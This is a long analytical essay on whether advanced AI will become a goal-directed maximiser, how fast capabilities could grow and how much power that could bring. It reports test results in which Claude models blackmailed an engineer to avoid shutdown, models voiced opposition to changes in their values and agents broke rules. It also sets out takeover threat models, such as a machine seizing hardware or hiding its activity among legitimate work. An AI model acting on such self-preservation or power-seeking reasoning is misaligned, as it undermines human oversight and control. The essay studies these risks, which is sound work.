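These objections are compatible with a weaker claim, that machines will probably become more coherent in situations they meet often and where mistakes have serious consequences. But even a machine that tries to become more coherent might fail, as Grace (2022) shows in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular,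 because it now treats bananas, oranges and pears as equal but prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace suspects that such failed repairs are less common than successful ones, but she doesn't know.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argues that even if advanced machines satisfy all the axioms, we still can't infer that they have goals in the ordinary sense. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives it 1 point whenever it does what it was going to do anyway and 0 points otherwise. The agent gets the highest possible total, so it perfectly maximises this function.

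One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. By this construction it maximises utility, and nobody can pump money out of it, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. It has no reason to acquire spare parts or stop people from unplugging it, whereas a machine whose goal was to make as many twitches as possible happen would have reason to do both. The two might behave identically for years, and we can't tell from the axioms which one we have.

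The same device lets us count the machine that bought the chips as coherent. We could say that it values having chip A on Monday, then chip C on Tuesday, and so on through the week, in which case its purchases gave it what it values. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. We therefore can't predict anything from the claim that a machine maximises expected utility until we add a claim about what sort of thing it values.

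Shah argues that a twitching robot could contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its movements. Shah offers this as a reply to the objection that the robot isn't intelligent and so tells us nothing about superintelligence. By Legg and Hutter's definition, the robot is not intelligent, since it would collect hardly any reward. Shah says that if we define intelligence as goal-driven, we may not want to build superintelligence, because other machines could be just as useful without the same risks.

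A better reply from defenders of the coherence argument is that developers don't choose utility functions at random. They train machines on tasks and grade the results, and a machine that runs in circles or twitches will score poorly. This training favours machines that are good at bringing about particular outcomes, and expected utility is a reasonable model of those machines. I think this reply is correct, but it relies on facts about training and not on the axioms. Shah doesn't deny that people might build goal-directed agents, only that the agents' intelligence alone would show them to be goal-directed.

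### Weak agents and bounded services

Many kinds of machine are possible between a twitching robot and a paperclip maximiser. Grace begins with a thermostat, which keeps a room at 68 degrees by switching the heating on and off. A better one might also open and close the windows. A machine far along the same scale upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees. All these machines push towards the same outcome, but only those near the far end look for new ways to achieve it.

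Grace uses the term "weak pseudo-agents" for machines that promote an outcome without searching for every opportunity to do so. Her example is a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without ever discovering a strange new way to do it, and nothing in it would push it to become more coherent. Similarly, an AI that helps make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast as a good manager does, without considering whether to manipulate everybody's brains.

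In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that superhuman ability could come from an economy built on many limited AI services instead of from one agent. Each service would perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component, and stop when it had delivered the result. Together the services could cover almost every domain. Some would help to develop new services, so AI could speed up its own development without any single machine improving itself.

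Drexler's collection of services could meet a definition of superintelligence based only on breadth and performance, yet no part of it would need a lasting goal. This is a strong reply to anyone who infers a single-minded agent from superhuman ability. It is less reassuring about what people will build, because somebody has to combine the services, and a customer who wants a company run from day to day may prefer to have a machine do that too. People could insist on approving each plan, but approving plans they don't understand would add little protection.

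### Why developers might build agents anyway

MIRI claims that solving long problems is itself goal-directed behaviour. This counts against Grace's household robot as a model of highly capable AI, because the robot works only in situations its rules cover, and a long project would soon present one they don't cover.

The claim is weaker for systems that provide bounded services. A system that develops a new drug could work persistently for a year and then stop, with no goals for what happens afterwards. Long-term planning requires a goal that lasts as long as the plan, but the goal can differ between projects and need not be one that more resources would always help achieve.

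Commercial demand also favours agents. Grace explains that a system without goals can do much of the same intellectual work, but a person has to decide what to do and request each piece. An agent makes those decisions itself. In 2022 she described a scenario in which buyers mostly want systems that transform inputs into outputs. That scenario has become less likely, because companies already sell AI agents that write software and operate computers with little supervision.

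However, customers want an agent that does what they meant. If strong maximisers tend to cause disasters when their goals are slightly wrong, weaker ones should cause smaller problems first, and customers will avoid them. Grace compares these customers to employers, who often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to favour an intermediate level of agency, but one higher than would be best for society, because some of the harm will fall on people other than the customer.

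Grace therefore thinks the answer depends on how strong the pressure towards maximisation is and how much maximisation a disaster would require. We know neither, so we can't conclude that the pressure is strong enough just because it exists.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of maximisation in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, because models don't always give the same answer.

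They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the answers as well as possible. The model they used predicts how often a language model will prefer x to y:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability. For example, if x has an average utility of 1 and y has an average utility of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the language model will choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If the formula also predicts the model's other choices well, the model's preferences resemble a single ranking.

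The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, whereas random answers would do so a quarter of the time. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results, as expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate a model's utilities from its internal activity, and these estimates were more accurate for larger models.

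These results are good evidence that larger models give more consistent answers, but a system can rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring any of them about. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option they had given the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that the rankings extend beyond forced choices. However, this evidence still concerns only what models say they would do, and even the largest models often named a different option.

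GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models' answers showed an aversion to outcomes that would give them coercive power, which counts against a general preference for control. But their answers also showed more opposition to future changes in their values, as the argument for goal-content integrity predicts. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

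### Do failures follow a pattern?

A machine that pursues the wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models do this by asking them the same questions many times, usually at least thirty. They divided the errors into bias, which is the error of the typical answer, and variance, which is the scatter around it:

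error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For example, suppose the right answer is 10 and three systems each answer four times.

| Answers | Average squared error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 11, 13, 11, 13 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The top system misses in the same way every time, as a machine with a wrong goal might. The bottom one is just as inaccurate on average, but its errors have no consistent direction.

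Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Difficulty explains part of this, since hard questions take longer. But among answers to the same question, the longer attempts were also more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

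Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, while on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

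Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this for the models and tasks they tested, but error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a large model has 1 and 2, incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.67 even though the large model is more accurate and more consistent.

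A wrong goal was also unlikely to show up in these tests. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objective for their tasks was close to what people wanted. Where the two differ, they worry that bias from the badly chosen objective would make up most of the remaining error as models improve and other errors shrink. A hidden goal that affected only occasional answers would also look like variance.

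They also offer a theoretical reason to doubt that AI will become an optimiser. A language model produces a sequence of states, and only a vanishingly small fraction of all systems that do this optimise a fixed objective. Like MIRI's comparison of goals to lottery tickets, this argument leaves out training, in which developers deliberately select for success at reaching objectives.

### How far do trained values generalise?

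Grace doubts that small errors in a machine's values would be disastrous. Image generators that learn from photographs almost never produce a face without a nose, and she suggests that AI might learn human values about as well. People's values differ too, so a machine's values could be slightly wrong without being worse than a human stranger's. The comparison with faces is fair as long as the machine meets situations like those in its training, but a superintelligence would encounter many that nobody had met before.

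Anthropic's experiments with its Claude models bear on that problem. Earlier tests had put models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and some did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to prevent this by measuring how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved across three such tests after additional training. The amounts are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

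| Additional training | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with good ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which an AI advises a user about a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

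The advice conversations had the same effect as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the tests, even though the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal, since the rate rose to 19 per cent when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step where Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

Training on cases that resembled the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so it could make a model look safer than it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues think that training directly on such a test is likely to "narrowly fix the symptom" and leave the underlying problem in place.

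These findings do not suggest a single hidden goal behind the misbehaviour. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which is hard to explain if the model was consistently pursuing its own survival. Kutasov and colleagues think gaps in the model's safety training led it to treat the test as the start of a dramatic story and act as AIs do in fiction. But a machine without a single goal can still be dangerous, and values that change with context are hard to rely on.

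### From current models to much stronger ones

The studies of preferences and the studies of failures can both be right, because a model may rank outcomes consistently and still carry out long tasks erratically. Both groups of studies mostly tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. They are evidence against the idea that greater ability automatically brings a single stable goal, but they don't show what further training will produce.

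Extrapolating from erratic behaviour may mislead, because developers who want machines to complete long projects must make them much steadier or teach them to correct their mistakes. If a project takes a thousand steps and any mistake ruins it, a machine that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.99 per cent, it will finish about nine times in ten. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers. They point out that this is often impractical in the physical world, where a machine can't undo its actions, but a software agent can test its work and restore an earlier version.

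Such improvements make a machine pursue its objective more consistently, but they do not determine what that objective is. Consistency makes the machine safer if the objective is right, but if it is wrong, scattered accidents give way to steady pursuit of the wrong thing. A more capable machine might also recognise when people are testing it, and good test results would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

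Evidence from real use is also hard to interpret. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed several cases of misbehaviour by its agents. An agent that breaks a rule might have misunderstood its instructions, pushed too hard to finish the task, or pursued some goal of its own, and a single incident rarely shows which. Researchers could learn more by changing the task. An agent that was merely too persistent should stop attempting the forbidden action once it no longer helps with the work, whereas an agent with a lasting goal should keep attempting similar actions across unrelated tasks.

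## How far beyond human ability could real systems go, and how much power would that bring?

A machine that steadily pursued a harmful goal could do only as much damage as its abilities and circumstances allowed. To defeat humanity, it would need abilities well beyond ours and a way to turn them into control over the physical world. AIXI isn't evidence that real machines will get that far, because no computer can run it. People who expect rapid progress usually argue that machines will improve machines, and by late 2026 AI companies had some evidence of this from their own research.

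### The intelligence explosion

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design a better machine, which would design a better one still, and so on. This is a reason to expect improvement to continue, but it doesn't establish how far or how fast. An explosion requires the gains to stay large. If the first machine designs one that is 50 per cent better, the second designs one that is 25 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving, then each machine improves on the one before, but none reaches 2.4 times the ability of the first.

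Bostrom's 2014 book expresses the problem as an equation, which Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines in detail:

dI/dt = O ÷ R

The left-hand side is the rate at which a system's intelligence, I, grows. O is optimisation power, which here means the effort put into improving the system, not Yudkowsky's measure of how rare an outcome is. R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. Human engineers supply the effort at first, but a system that works on itself contributes more as it becomes more intelligent.

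The outcome then depends on how recalcitrance changes. For a simple comparison, suppose intelligence starts at 1, the system's effort equals its intelligence, and human engineers contribute nothing.

| Recalcitrance | Growth per year | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (R = 2) | I ÷ 2 | 1.65 | 2.59 | 148 |
| Rises with intelligence (R = 2 × I) | 1 ÷ 2 | 1.50 | 1.95 | 6 |
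| Falls as intelligence rises (R = 2 ÷ I) | I² ÷ 2 | 2.00 | 20 | No value; infinite at 2 years |

If recalcitrance, the difficulty of making the system more intelligent, stays constant, the system improves at a rate proportional to its intelligence, so growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, and the system gains the same amount every year. If recalcitrance falls, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity after two years, which no real quantity can do. Genewein and colleagues expect various frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape well before then, but say nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

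The three curves are still fairly close together after one year, so early data can't easily tell us which one we are on.

Benthall also points out that Bostrom doesn't provide units for intelligence, and the choice of units can decide whether there is an explosion. The Legg–Hutter score can't exceed 1, so it can't grow exponentially for long. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1, so if a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Anyone who predicts an explosion needs to say which quantity will explode, such as the amount of research that machines complete in a year.

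### Does each improvement get harder?

Benthall thinks recalcitrance may well rise, because a system would find the easy improvements first and then have to search harder for the rest. He examines prediction, a skill that contributes to many others, including hacking and manipulating people. A system that predicts by Bayes' rule has four ways to get better:

- It can calculate more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
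- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better prior beliefs, but without evidence it has no intelligent way to choose them.
- It can collect better data, but it has to interact with the world to do so.

He concludes that a system can't cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own code, and suggests that policymakers should worry more about who has access to data.

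The weakness in this argument is that a limit slows a system down only when the system gets close to it, and Benthall doesn't estimate how close present systems are. Genewein and colleagues report that algorithms have become about three times as efficient every year for a decade, so each year developers could reach the same performance with a third of the computation. Companies also relax the limits on hardware and data by buying new chips for their systems and letting the systems run experiments. Benthall accepts that growth would then depend on how quickly hardware and data become harder to obtain, and he describes his case as "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

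In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that we would need very strong evidence before believing that AI systems' abilities could grow fast for long enough to leave people far behind. He cites research finding that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that one slow stage can hold up a whole process, and that physical resources eventually run short. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, for instance at chess and weather forecasting.

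Chip density kept doubling for decades because the industry hired more and more researchers. Rapid progress may therefore still be possible as ideas get harder to find, if machines can supply the extra research effort. Genewein and colleagues describe this as a race between two exponential processes, in which a small difference in growth rates matters a great deal. If the available effort triples every year while the effort required for each advance doubles, progress will be about 58 times as fast after ten years. If the effort required grows 3.5-fold a year instead, progress will fall to about a fifth of its original speed over the same period. They warn that the difference between the two rates is hard to measure early on.

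### Growth from other sources

Machines could also pass human ability without designing their successors. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence. First, developers could keep increasing computing power, data and model size. Second, they could discover a different kind of algorithm. Third, large groups of AI agents could achieve together what none could alone. The fourth pathway is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. Progress on one pathway could help with the others.

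Only the first has enough history for a numerical forecast. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. These multiply to 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". After ten years, that would be a factor of ten billion, so for each copy of an AI system that people can run today, they could run more copies than there are human beings.

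That projection is hard to believe over a full decade. If annual spending on hardware began at $100 billion and grew 2.5-fold each year, it would end the decade at about $950 trillion, several times what the world now produces in a year. Genewein and colleagues also calculate that if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given task at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion now would then cost at most about $244,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten.

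More computation may not bring a proportional increase in ability. If each new step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in compute will produce one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it will grow tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues regard both as possible, along with anything in between. They also mention an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text to train on later this decade, although AI systems may be able to generate useful data through simulations and practice.

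### Evidence of acceleration in 2026

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published the most detailed outside study so far of AI's contribution to AI research. Its team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), though AI companies give it access to their models.

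*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but the unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

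AI progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI assistance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A new technique of that kind can raise the pace once without starting a feedback loop. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration it saw at Anthropic. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

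If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). In a simplified version of her calculation, computing power and better algorithms each contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power grows as before, algorithms must contribute three units instead of one.

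Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, and the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If the number of experiments stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery therefore takes nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which further increases the labour needed. Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold increase in research labour, and she notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

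Other indicators suggest a large effect but leave its size uncertain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI took over much of the work, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimates from the same figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumes the new code is as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

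OpenAI estimates in its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), that its agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

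Such gaps matter because the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast, however quickly machines did the other nine tenths. OpenAI's September report says that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Partly for this reason, OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agents' activity.

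These findings are good evidence that AI now contributes a substantial part of the effort in Bostrom's equation, but they are much less informative about recalcitrance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

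In her model, algorithms would have to contribute seven units to double the pace again, from four units to eight. That would require 49 times the original labour, even before allowing for harder discoveries. Copying AI systems might supply that much labour, but a single doubling can't show that it will, because a one-off rise to a faster steady pace would look the same so far.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the speed of research separately from immediate danger. It agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

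### From greater ability to a decisive advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a technological lead large enough for its owner "to achieve complete world domination". He thinks a system that underwent an intelligence explosion would probably gain one. Fast growth alone wouldn't guarantee this, because the advantage depends on how far behind everyone else is.

Suppose two machines follow the same curve from the earlier table, with one about five weeks ahead. With constant recalcitrance, the leader is always about 5 per cent more intelligent than its rival. With falling recalcitrance, the leader is twice as intelligent as its rival after 1.9 years and 11 times as intelligent about a month later. A short lead becomes overwhelming only if growth is faster than exponential, or if the leader can use its advantage to stop its rival from catching up.

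The defence of the standard argument given earlier needs a list of tasks that would decide a conflict. Bostrom offers one in his account of "cognitive superpowers": strategy, manipulating people, hacking, technological research, economic productivity and improving intelligence. Benthall notes that an intelligence explosion would require only the abilities involved in the last of these. A system could therefore start one while still poor at manipulation or strategy, and acquire those skills later.

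Even so, no machine would be all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues list several limits that apply to any intellect. The table gives examples, each with a reason it might protect people less than it seems to.

| Limit | Example | Why it may not protect people |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light, and erasing information takes energy | People are nowhere near these limits, so a machine could go far beyond us and still respect them |
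| Real time | Nobody can rush an experiment on a living organism if no simulation is accurate enough | Work done entirely in software has few such delays |
| Construction | Building a factory takes time, materials and energy | A machine could use existing factories or persuade people to build new ones |
| Incomplete knowledge | No instrument measures anything with perfect precision | People who oppose the machine have the same problem |
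| Complexity | Some problems take an impossible amount of computation in the worst case | A good approximate answer is often enough |

Genewein and colleagues admit that such limits don't settle whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as stop people from ageing. The limits are most informative when we can quantify them.

In a system like the weather, small errors grow quickly. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless after twenty days. Instruments a thousand times as precise would reduce the initial error to a thousandth. But ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so after about twenty days the error would be as large as the old forecast's initial error. The new forecast would last about forty days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only about twenty more. A more intelligent forecaster might make better use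 of the measurements, but it couldn't recover details that nobody had measured.

Unpredictability limits a machine's foresight more than its control. A captain doesn't need a month's forecast to cross an ocean, because she can change course every day as the weather changes. If a machine observed and reacted faster than people, it could adjust to an unpredictable world in the same way. Unpredictability is a greater obstacle to a plan that depends on one attempt, such as a sudden takeover that would provoke millions of people to respond in unforeseen ways.

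### Intelligence, power and forecasting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that debates about risk should concentrate on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have changed little over the past few thousand years, but technology has made people far more powerful. On this view, how much a machine can do depends on its intelligence and also on the equipment, money and permissions it has, and people make many of the decisions about those.

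Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines will outperform us at everything by as much as they do at chess. They think people are already close to the best possible performance on many important tasks, because the remaining errors come from chance. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and use simple tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

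Chance could produce such a ceiling in forecasting. Forecasters are often scored by the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that events of some kind happen 70 per cent of the time and nobody could know more than that. A perfect forecaster would always say 70 per cent and score 0.21 on average, which no amount of intelligence could improve on. A weaker one who always said 60 per cent would score 0.22.

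Contests in which people and AI systems forecast the same political events can test the prediction. If people are close to the limit, AI systems that catch up with them should level off at about human accuracy. If the systems pull well ahead and stay there, the limit must be higher than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. A single win wouldn't settle this, because contest results depend on luck as well as skill.

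### Speed, copies and numbers

A machine might become powerful even if its judgement were never much better than a good human expert's. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power. A language model can read several books in seconds. Developers can copy a system with everything it has learned, so they can train one expert and have thousands. The copies can share their experience, and developers can restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. An AI system that only equalled professional forecasters could still answer thousands of questions in the time they take to discuss one.

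This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the danger depends on a machine close to the theoretical limit of intelligence. It also fits a definition of superintelligence that compares a system with tens of thousands of human experts, since a large enough collection of machines, each no better than a single expert, might meet it. But adding machines helps less than one might expect when other things limit the work. In Cotra's simple model of research, a hundred times as much labour with the same computing power for experiments produces discoveries only ten times as fast.

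Speed has a similar limit. If a ten-year project consists of four years of thinking and six years of waiting for experiments, a machine that thinks ten times as fast will finish it in 6.4 years, and one that thinks infinitely fast will still need six. Either machine could save more time by running experiments in parallel or finding ways to do without some of them, but that saving would come from a better plan and more equipment as well as faster thought.

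Copies of one system also tend to have the same blind spots. Averaging the answers of a thousand copies removes most of the error if their mistakes are unrelated, but if they all misunderstand a situation in the same way, the average will be as wrong as any single answer. A thousand people with different training might do better. Opponents who discovered a weakness in one copy could exploit it in every other copy.

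These obstacles matter least in software, where a machine can test its ideas almost immediately and discard the failures. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand weaknesses in the Linux operating system. These could let someone with access to a computer gain greater control of it. The system confirmed the weaknesses and drafted repairs, but an attacker could have used the same ability to break in. Hacking is one of the superpowers Bostrom lists, so an overwhelming lead in it could matter a great deal even if the machine remained ordinary at forecasting elections.

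Whether superhuman hacking ability would bring a decisive advantage depends on what the defenders have. Genewein and colleagues expect both attackers and defenders to use more AI as it becomes cheaper. A defender has to protect every important system while an attacker needs only one way in, but defenders can repair their software before anyone attacks it and disconnect compromised machines. A new model far better than anything the defenders could use would be most dangerous before they had repaired the weaknesses it could find.

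Running many copies of a program is expensive, even though making them costs almost nothing. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers already use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. A machine that relied on running many copies of itself would need a large share of the world's chips and electricity, which people own and could switch off if they recognised the danger in time. It would have to take control of that hardware or hide its activity among legitimate work, unless companies chose to run the copies themselves. They might, because if they find AI agents useful, they have good commercial reasons to run millions of them and give them access to money, computer systems and factories.

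## Does the case for existential risk need the idea of an extreme optimiser?

Several arguments for existential risk do not require a maximiser, let alone one close to AIXI, and some do not require a machine that seeks power. But each relies on some other premise that critics dispute.

### Planners instead of maximisers

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes "APS" systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. "Advanced" means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. "Planning" means that they make and carry out plans, using a model of the world. "Strategically aware" means that this model is good enough to predict roughly what would happen if they gained more computing power or stopped people from switching them off.

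An APS system can be poor at most things, so it need not be superintelligent. It may plan only some of the time, and its objectives may be complicated, short-term or different from one situation to the next. Carlsmith uses "more intelligent than humans" to mean better at activities such as planning, learning and communicating, and says explicitly that he does not mean optimisation power. The definition of an APS system still excludes a robot that twitches at random, because it doesn't plan, and AlphaGo, because it plans but models only the Go board.

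His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. In 2021 he gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
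| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, so the table is more useful for finding where people disagree than for estimating the risk. The first two premises are easier to accept now that companies sell agents that plan and act with little supervision. If we set both to 100 per cent and keep his other numbers, the product is about 10 per cent.

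This argument doesn't depend on capable machines becoming single-minded or on one machine defeating everybody else. Many systems of similar strength could compete with one another while people lost out to all of them. Carlsmith compares our position with that of chimpanzees, which have little say over their future even though no single human rules the world.

Carlsmith also doesn't assume that machines that seek power will get it. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far less than it would take to end human control. He expects smaller disasters to lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. But a warning doesn't guarantee an adequate response. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments had still not solved climate change when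 he wrote.

The argument does depend on instrumental convergence, which Carlsmith considers the best reason to expect AI to seek power. Thorstad therefore directs his objections in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* at the third and fourth premises. But Carlsmith needs less than Bostrom's thesis about almost any goal, because the fourth premise concerns only some of the systems that people deploy. He also counts a system as safe in practice if it never seeks power in the situations it meets. Developers can work towards that by shaping the system's objectives and limiting what it can do and where it operates. The dispute is then about how well these measures work, which we can investigate without settling what all possible agents would want.

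### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control of their future even if every machine did what its owner asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Voting and boycotts help too, but they are easier to ignore when nobody needs the people who vote or boycott. If AI could do almost all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions would have much less reason to look after people.

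In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century. Suppose output is now 100 units and AI eventually makes the economy ten times as large.

| | Output | Workers' share | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Relative disempowerment | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Absolute disempowerment | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |

In the middle row, workers are richer than before but direct a much smaller part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues warn that prosperity could hide this change. In the bottom row, workers have half their old income in a booming economy, and AI companies may also outbid them for land and energy. People could make up the difference if they owned shares in those companies or received payments from the state.

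State payments could also weaken citizens' influence over their government. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens tend to be less responsive to them, and the same might be true of a government funded by taxes on AI companies. It would no longer depend on its citizens, even though they would depend on it for their income. An uprising would also be harder, because automated forces might fire on a crowd when human soldiers would sometimes refuse.

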